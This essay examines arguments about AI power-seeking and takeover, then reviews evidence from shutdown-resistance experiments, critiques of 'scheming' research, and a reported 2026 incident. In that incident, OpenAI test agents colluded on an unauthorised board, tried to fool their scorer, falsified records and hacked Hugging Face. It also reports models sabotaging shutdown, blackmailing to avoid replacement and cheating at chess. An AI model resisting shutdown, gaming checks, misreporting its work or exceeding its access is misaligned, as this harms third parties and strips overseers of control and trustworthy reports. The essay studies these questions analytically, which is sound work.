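The usual reply defines goals by behaviour. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) takes an AI's goal to be whatever it acts towards achieving. A chess program has a goal in this sense, although it isn't alive and has no feelings about winning. You can predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to win, and if you block one line of attack, it looks for another. A stone rolling downhill also tends to end up at the bottom, but it doesn't have a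 goal, because it just stops if you put a wall in its way.

Some philosophers hold that current language models fully have beliefs, desires and intentions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite this view, which Cappelen has defended elsewhere. Takeover arguments don't depend on this controversial view, because a system that reliably gets round obstacles to an outcome people don't want is dangerous whether or not it has such mental states.

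Trained systems can pursue goals that their designers didn't choose, including some that nobody specified. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes two experiments with simple agents, neither of which sought power. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head, which satisfied what they had literally specified. In the other, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, although nobody had specified that goal.

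The objection is partly right, because it is a mistake to assume that fear, resentment or a love of domination comes with intelligence. But in the takeover arguments, survival and power are means to other ends, so these motives aren't needed. Optimists also anthropomorphize if they expect a machine to be decent because intelligent people often are. In a passage quoted in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not care about loyalty, fairness or its reputation.

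### Whether rising costs would stop a paperclip maximiser

Mueller also makes an economic argument against Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. As the machine uses up the cheapest steel and energy, each extra paperclip costs more to make. A sensible producer stops when the next unit costs more than it is worth, so the machine would stop long before it consumed the planet.

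This works for a company, which compares costs and revenue in money. But a machine that values only paperclips counts its costs in paperclips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opening each mine uses material that could have become 1 million paperclips. The first mine yields enough metal for 10 million, the fifth for 2 million and the tenth for 1.1 million. The machine opens all ten, because even the last one adds 100,000 paperclips. It would not open an eleventh that yielded only 900,000. Rising costs do limit how many mines it opens, but harm to people does not affect that limit. As Gallow puts it, a cost is something you don't want, so claims about an agent's costs are also claims about its desires.

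Mueller's argument is more convincing if the machine has to buy its materials on a limited budget. High prices would then stop it, whatever its goal, unless it could steal what it needed or take control of the supply. Rising costs would also matter to a machine that wanted only a few paperclips, or that wanted other things as well. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, notes that some possible agents would be easy to satisfy or would care only about the near future. Mueller has therefore given a reason to ask whether real systems will have a single unlimited goal, but no reason to think that one that did would stop.

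### Whether "intelligence" has two meanings

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses writers on AI risk of defending this modest claim about what is possible and then relying on a stronger one that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Writers who do this are making an error.

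The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different charge. They reduce the takeover argument to two premises:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, like a human's but greater, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. An argument that switches between two meanings of a word is invalid, even if each premise is plausible on its own.

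They then try giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because a superhuman mind should be able to reflect on its goals and change them, as people can. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise looks doubtful. A superhuman chess program has no information about anything beyond the board, so it would need some way to start taking into account its power supply or its opponent's psychology.

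Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. In takeover arguments, such a program could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They argue that if the program can think about things outside the game, such as electricity, it should also be able to ask whether the game is worth winning.

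Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, provided it works across a wide range of situations. Such a system can think about electricity, psychology and ethics, because all three help it predict what people will do. It can also consider whether something is better than winning at Go, but it can consider that claim without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the Moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" just means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that something is better than winning is also false. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the system may accept the claim and still have no reason to care about suffering.

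Häggström makes the same point in his account of reflection. An agent deciding whether to replace its goal can judge the options only by its present goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which is usually the one it has. It would change its goal if, for example, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, and offered a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips in return, because changing would then lead to more paperclips.

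This answers the charge that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, but Häggström admits that his reasoning is partly circular. It assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending. Müller and Cannon could still be right if three contested philosophical claims all hold:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
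- Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Someone who gave each claim a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the combination a 12.5% chance. Even if all the claims were true, humanity might not be safe. If morality required maximizing pleasure, a perfectly moral machine might replace people with something that felt more pleasure per kilogram.

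There may also be possibilities between the two extremes. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with picturing an AI's changing goals as a path through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a path could end almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is right, every path ends at the same place. Paths may instead tend to end at one of a few places, in which case developers would need to start a system near a good one.

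Researchers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational, because it hasn't failed to take the means to any goal it still has. But Gallow finds that rational choice does favour keeping one's desires. Both analyses concern an agent with definite goals. Häggström thinks people revise their goals partly because they don't know clearly what they want. A network trained on human writing might have similarly muddled tendencies, in which case neither analysis would predict its behaviour well.

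### Knowing what people want and doing it

Language models have made the question of moral knowledge more practical. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad concludes that a capable system need not interpret instructions as crudely as the agent that put a bucket over its head.

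That is a good reply to stories in which a brilliant machine misunderstands a simple request, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do. Turner (2022) points out in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that an AI might know perfectly well what its designers wanted and still act on a different objective. Cotra's imaginary model Alex would also have given GPT-4o's answer, because graders would have rewarded it. To tell whether moral knowledge guides a model's actions, researchers have to watch how it acts when doing the right thing would put it at a disadvantage and it doesn't expect anyone to check.

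### Useful, likely and catastrophic

The claim that machines will seek power usually rests on instrumental convergence, and people use that name for claims of very different strength. Thorstad separates three of them:

- **Goal realisation:** having power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

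A takeover argument needs to show that an AI would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but the familiar examples mostly support the weaker claim that power would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI might find power useful and still give it up for something else it valued.

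Gallow similarly distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, it would be irrational for it to accumulate resources first.

A defender might say that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the effort wouldn't matter. Gallow answers that this assumes something about what the machine regards as a drawback. That is a fair objection to an argument that is supposed to assume nothing about the machine's goals. But the time and compute a task takes depend partly on ability, so scaling could make seeking power more attractive to an agent that had little else to lose by it.

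### A small case of Turner's theorem

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a small example, an agent can let its operators shut it down, or it can stay on and choose one of three outcomes, A, B or C. Only the final outcome counts, so there are four possible results. Each result is assigned a random reward by the same method, with no ties.

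Each of the four results is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in only one case in four. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the results, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. If staying on led to 99 results instead of three, shutdown would be best in one case in a hundred.

The agent in this example has no survival instinct. In most cases it stays on because most of the outcomes it might aim for can be reached only if it does. This is the best answer to the objection that only a living thing could have a reason to avoid being switched off.

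Turner and colleagues measure the power an agent has in a state *s* by the formula

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

V\* is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. R(*s*) is the reward for the present state, which the formula subtracts because power concerns only the future. E averages over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step.

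In the example, suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent stays forever in the final state it reaches. Its power after shutdown is 0.5, the average of a single random reward. If it stays on and can still choose between A, B and C, its power is 0.75, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

The theorems extend this to more complicated environments. Suppose the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, perhaps with different labels. Then, as Thorstad explains, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. A related theorem gives the same result for how often moving towards the larger set of options is best. "Most" in these theorems refers to a count of rearranged rewards, so it doesn't estimate how many real AI systems will behave in a given way.

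The original theorems cover only agents that act optimally, which no real system does. Turner later extended them to many other ways of making decisions and showed that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake. At the time, he thought most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world.

### What the theorem does not establish

The largest gap in the argument for power-seeking is that a machine's goals are trained, not random. Thorstad compares an agent that accepts shutdown to a person who helps an old lady across the road instead of robbing her. The person could have committed many other crimes, such as blackmail or murder, and most rearrangements of their values would favour one of these crimes. That doesn't mean the person narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because their upbringing made some values much more likely than others. Training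 does the same for a machine.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training succeeds 99% of the time in making an agent prefer shutdown whenever its operators ask for it, and leaves the agent's goals random the other 1% of the time. Staying on then best serves the agent's goals in 0.75% of cases (1% × 3/4), compared with 75% if its goals were always random. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 99% success rate, which can't be derived from the theorem.

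Training could also produce goals that are more dangerous than random ones. An agent that is rewarded only for finishing tasks, and can't finish any while it is off, may learn to rank shutdown last. So the figure of three cases in four isn't an upper limit on the risk, and a critic who shows that goals aren't random would still need to show that they are safe.

Thorstad's second challenge concerns how the theorem counts options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of connected states in which the agent does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around inside Dreamland but never leave. In the small example, if Dreamland replaces the one shutdown result with nine, the best of the twelve possible results is in Dreamland 75% of the time. The same reasoning that implied agents would resist shutdown now implies that most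 agents will enter Dreamland.

One could sensibly respond that an agent wouldn't care how many sheep it counted, so the nine results should count as one. But that requires knowing something about what the agent wants. A defender can reasonably say that useful AI systems will mostly have goals in the outside world, because people will give them work to do there, and a system in Dreamland can't do that work. This is a plausible assumption about how companies will build AI, but it isn't part of the theorem.

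Avoiding shutdown is also far short of taking control of the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for this. Power in Turner's sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to help people or save the whales. Similarly, Cappelen and colleagues note that states often seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

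### Why Gallow finds no general drive to survive

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He finds that such an agent would have only three tendencies, towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires and choices that give it more options later. He doesn't find that it would generally favour survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

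This is consistent with the small example, in which staying on was best three times out of four, because the example is a case of Gallow's third tendency. If you compare shutdown with outcome A alone, each is better half the time. Staying on has an advantage only because it comes with three outcomes to choose from. Survival often brings more choices, but it could lead to just one outcome, and then the advantage would disappear.

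The preference for certainty can instead make shutdown more likely to be the best option. If the rewards are still spread evenly between 0 and 1, but A, B and C are each replaced by a coin toss between two outcomes of its own, the chance that shutdown is best rises from 25% to 32.5%. Averaging over a toss partly cancels out extreme results, so a toss is less likely than a certain outcome to have a very high average reward. If A, B and C each lead unpredictably to a very large number of outcomes, the chance that shutdown is best approaches 50%. Gallow says he has no idea which tendency would be stronger in a realistic decision.

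He also doubts the assumption that an AI's desires would be random. He thinks a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want any of the countless alternatives.

### Tarsney's qualified defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. He thinks the claim that such agents seek power by default contains an important truth, and he proves a version of it that assumes less about the agent's environment than Turner's does. The agent in his proof has random goals, meaning that every outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, and it chooses whatever gives it the best results on average.

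Tarsney defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including gambles between them. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the situation expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and can do other things as well. Free information also fits, because the agent can always ignore it.

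Real choices usually close off some options and open others, so it may be impossible to say which choice gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can either eliminate one and leave the others equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. The table shows how much each kind of influence is worth on average to two agents.

| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
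|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is happy with every result but one wants to rule that one out, while an agent that likes only one result wants to improve its chances of getting it. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose, so you would need to know something about their goals first.

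The prediction becomes much stronger if an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever such an agent wants, no other position could be better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But an attempt to take control could fail. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and a failed attempt leads to the worst. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is then worth *p*. If the agent expects *u* from continuing as it is, it should make the attempt only if *p* is greater than *u*. An agent that already expects 0.9 needs more than a 90% chance of success, while one that expects 0.1 needs only more than 10%.

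Scaling matters to this calculation because a more capable system might have a higher *p*, so it could start to seek power without any change in its goals. Its good behaviour when it was weak would then be poor evidence of what it would do later. But the calculation assumes that the agent has no objection to taking power as such. Training might give it one, and Tarsney accepts that such an aversion could outweigh the benefits.

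An AI can gain power without people losing any. In Tarsney's example, each of several friends ordering a pizza would accept whatever toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, so the argument for takeover still depends on misalignment. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that alignment will be hard, but he says that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

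### Goals come in degrees

Most of this mathematics describes an agent that always does whatever best serves a fixed set of preferences. No physical system can do this, because the calculations are too large. Grace therefore describes goal-directedness as something like a spectrum. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, and one that also opens and closes the windows is further along. A system far beyond that would keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by funding research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. People are somewhere in between.

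A system could be very useful without being near the far end. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so or try to make itself more consistent. A more sophisticated system might plan a supermarket's strategy and forecast its sales but never consider manipulating everybody's brains to raise profits, because it had learned to behave like a businessperson.

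Some people argue that such systems would gradually move along the spectrum, because an agent with inconsistent preferences loses out and so has a reason to correct them. Grace doubts that this always works. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such failed corrections are less common than successful ones, but the speed and direction of the process are empirical questions.

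Companies also have commercial reasons both to build systems that pursue goals and to limit how they do so. A company wants a system that can plan how to reach an objective, since otherwise a person has to, but not one that uses means nobody expected, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules. In August 2022, Grace thought demand might stay mostly with systems that only turn an input into an output. Companies have since put a great deal of work into agents, which makes that possibility less reassuring. How persistently those agents pursue a goal when someone gets in the way is a separate question.

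Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad points out that a system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would fear it. To attempt a takeover, a system would have to care far too little about human control, or want something else so much that it outweighed the loss of that control. Grace asks how far a machine's values would be from human values after training, and thinks that more data could bring them closer. She compares this to programs trained on photographs, which hardly ever draw a face without a nose. A system that learned human values from examples might likewise include basic ones that a person would forget when trying to write them all down from memory.

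More data helps in this way only if training makes the system adopt the values in the examples. Grace makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to share those values, since its real goals could be almost anything. Ngo and colleagues' argument about deception concerns such a system. So more data could reduce ordinary errors in a system's values without removing the most dangerous kind.

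### Which charges hold

The critics have identified some real errors, and their other objections have good answers. Each objection leaves a question that researchers can answer only by studying trained systems.

| Charge | Verdict | What is left to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Machines aren't alive, so they can't have goals. | Answered. A goal can be a stable tendency to steer towards an outcome. | How persistently trained systems pursue goals when they meet obstacles |
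| People give machines human motives. | A real error if someone treats fear or ambition as part of intelligence. The main arguments don't need to. | Whether models pick up such motives from human text |
| Rising costs would stop a paperclip maximiser. | Answered for a machine that values only paperclips. | Whether training ever produces such an unlimited goal |
| The argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. | Answered, unless moral knowledge is enough to motivate any intelligent agent. | Whether models act on the moral knowledge they have |
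| Orthogonality shows only what is possible. | Correct. Using it as a forecast is a real error. | Which goals training makes likely |
| Power can be useful without being worth pursuing. | Correct. A takeover argument has to explain why the agent would accept the costs. | What agents give up, or refuse to give up, for more power |
| The power-seeking theorems assume random goals. | Correct. They show that resisting shutdown needs no survival instinct, but not how often it will happen. | How often trained systems resist correction, and whether this changes with scale |

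## Do AI models disobey more, or less, as they are scaled up?

AI models do not consistently disobey more or less as they are scaled up. More capable language models have more consistent preferences and rate changes to those preferences as worse, but most also rate coercive power as worse. When models fail at long tasks, they often fail too erratically to be pursuing any goal. The most serious disobedience so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. The model mainly responsible was about the same size as another model that played only a small part. Training seems to matter at least as much as size, though a more capable model can do more harm when it disobeys.

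### Whether larger models have firmer preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between the two events in each of many pairs. The pairs came from a list of 500 events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer with a single letter. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to cancel out any habit of picking the first option.

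They then looked for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples of options would be circular, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are. For the largest models, fewer than 1% were. In a separate test with open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

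More capable models gave lower ratings to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences, as the classical takeover argument predicts. But they also gave lower ratings to outcomes in which AI held coercive power, with a few exceptions. Models moderately liked other kinds of power, and this didn't change with scale.

Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured scale by scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Those scores also rise with better data and training, so the trends may not come from size itself. The models also answered with a single letter, and their choices had no consequences for them. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, but they don't show what it would do to protect itself. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate that current models actively resist having their values changed.

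### Whether failures become more erratic

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at how models fail when they carry out tasks. A model might steadily pursue the wrong goal, or it might behave so inconsistently that it pursues no goal at all. To tell these apart, the researchers gave a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

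Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always outputs 3 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that outputs 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has an error of 9, but all of it is variance. If a model outputs 1 and 5 equally often, its bias² is 9, its variance is 4 and its error is 13. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which in the last case is 4/13, or 31%.

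The researchers ran each question at least 30 times on Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, a family of Chinese models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Long attempts were much less consistent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

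Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at staying on course.

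These results don't mean that larger models are more erratic overall, because variance can fall even as its share of the error rises. Suppose a model's error falls from 10 to 2 as it grows, while the share from variance rises from 40% to 60%. Variance has fallen from 4 to 1.2, but bias has fallen faster, from 6 to 0.8.

The tasks also had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues think training for them rewarded roughly the right thing. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models improve. Takeover arguments mostly concern that case. The experiments therefore cast doubt on the idea that a model will drift by itself into single-mindedly pursuing a strange goal, but they provide much less evidence about a goal that training has rewarded.

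The findings of *Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still act incoherently over a thousand steps. So whether more scaling leads to determined disobedience depends partly on whether models learn to correct their own mistakes. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to a tenth, but Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent often can't undo a real-world action and try again.

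### Tests of resistance to shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fullest version of the experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

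Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut how often they resisted shutdown to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only after the researchers told it that the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a team at Google DeepMind objected that the instructions conflicted, since the models couldn't both finish the maths and allow the shutdown. The team ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, testing each version 1,000 times. They used a stricter standard, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

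| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked every time on o3 and o4-mini. If these models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have triggered it. But zero failures in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The team also didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted shutdown most often in Schlatter's experiment. And Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, so it may not have treated the threat as real.

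A commenter on Google DeepMind's post replied that the models resisted shutdown because being off would stop them from finishing a task, which is an example of instrumental convergence, and that a survival instinct was irrelevant. The commenter added that an explicit instruction can override this reasoning, but nobody can write one in advance for every undesirable action that might help a model succeed. Someone else answered that resisting shutdown to finish a task is different from a general tendency to preserve oneself, and that the experiment is evidence only of the first.

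The experiment is therefore good evidence against a survival instinct, though the main takeover arguments don't depend on one. It is also some evidence that models resist shutdown as a means to an end, but it shows that an instruction can easily remove that resistance in most models. Thorstad adds that none of the models was doing anything harmful, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would resist shutdown to keep causing a catastrophe.

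It is hard to tell from these results how scale affects disobedience. The most capable models resisted most, but GPT-5 and o3 nearly always complied once they were told to, while Grok 4, a model of the same generation, often did not. That points to differences in how the companies trained them.

### How researchers infer "scheming"

Researchers use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, argued that much of the evidence for scheming was poor. They compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers loved their animals, remembered the most impressive signs and didn't count the rest. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee Nim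 did, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has relied too much on anecdotes. In a famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by saying it was blind. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

Summerfield and colleagues also criticise the lack of proper comparisons. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers instructed them to, and the researchers warned that AI systems might hide their abilities. The result is equally consistent with models following instructions. In another, researchers reported that models cheated at chess, but their definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which might have been bad ones. They accept the finding for o3, which tried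 to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.

Some experiments make ordinary behaviour sound sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, may go back and forth between the two. If the instructions are instead "finish the task at all costs" and "shut yourself down", the same indecision looks like a fight for survival. In a well-known experiment, Claude blackmailed a fictional supervisor to prevent its own replacement, but the researchers acknowledged that they had closed off other ways for it to reach its goal.

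Summerfield and colleagues don't think scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They want researchers to state an ordinary explanation in advance, such as obedience or random error, and design experiments that could rule it out. They also distinguish propensity (how readily a model attempts something) from capability (whether it can succeed). An experiment in which researchers push a model towards blackmail reveals capability but provides little evidence about propensity.

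### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks, turned off some of the usual safeguards, and intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever answered correctly.

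*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by outside investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours, they had a method that produced the right answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly inferred that the automatic scorer would reject an answer if it detected cheating, so they spent the following days looking for ways to fool it.

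About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to learn more about how the scorer worked. They ran programs on dozens of the company's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security alarm went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the intrusion. The agents gained nothing by the attack, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they got their answers.

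In their written reasoning, the agents often noted that they were going beyond their task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others.

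The agents also falsified parts of their own records in more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied. All the falsifications they found were small, easily noticed trials. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators had just six days and relied heavily on AI systems that sometimes missed or misread things in the material.

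#### What scale had to do with it

The main model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI never released. It was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took the test and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. Size can't explain the difference unless far fewer copies of Sol were running. Training is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by a reader of the computer scientist Cal Newport's blog, says the company trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

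OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to this model. As the run continued, agents more often probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and sent each other unauthorised messages. In this case, more compute spent on reinforcement learning made the model less obedient, because some tasks were impossible and the training rewarded some of the probing and cheating.

Compute at run time also mattered. The agents behind the attack did an exceptional amount of reasoning, and some took greater risks the longer they continued. When OpenAI later tested the same kind of task with the instructions and software that normally surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

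Hägele and colleagues' results suggest that agents reasoning for so long should have failed erratically. In some ways they did, as they interfered with one another and never discovered that they were wrong about the scorer. But hundreds of them pursued the same aim for days. Hacking allows many failed attempts, and agents that share notes can correct one another's mistakes, so a large group may behave more consistently than any of its members.

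#### Two readings of the attack

Newport is more sceptical in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, arguing that if an agent takes thousands of steps without supervision, the result will drift from what you asked for. Newport also warns against treating models' written reasoning as a record of their motives, because models sometimes invent plausible reasons for their answers and were trained on many stories about rebellious machines. Newport first described the group as a few programs managing their own helpers, but corrected this after reading more of the investigators' report.

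Newport's warning weakens any claim about what the agents wanted, but not the evidence of what they did, which includes real break-ins and more than 70,000 messages and files. Drift also doesn't describe the episode very well, since the agents stayed focused on passing the test.

Scott Alexander wrote Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* before most of these details were public. He accepts that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking and that the agents were, in a sense, only trying to do as they were told, but so was the machine in Bostrom's paperclip story. On this view, once companies trained models to succeed at long tasks, misalignment was always likely to take the form of over-zealous task completion.

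In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, compares the incident with the cheating known six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up an answer. Cotra says that, by comparison, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company, which could be the first step towards a takeover.

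Interpretations differ less about what happened in July than about what comes next. Both OpenAI and the investigators describe agents trying to pass a test, not to gain lasting control over anyone, and Cotra agrees that the agents made little effort to hide from people. Over-zealous task completion is the account of their motives that best fits the evidence. But some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information because these might be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence, on a small scale and for a short-lived goal. "Halfway to takeover" is harder to defend as a measurement, because an agent whose goal ends with its test has little reason to keep power afterwards.

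Some of Summerfield and colleagues' complaints about earlier evidence don't apply to this incident. No researcher suggested the attack or wrote a story to encourage it, and the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to count instead of one striking example. OpenAI's later test with the ChatGPT software also provides the kind of comparison that many earlier studies lacked.

#### Whether such behaviour stays in laboratories

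Mueller has argued that behaviour of this kind stays in laboratories. That is no longer true of its effects, because Hugging Face was a real company that had no part in the test. There are other cases as well:

- Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.
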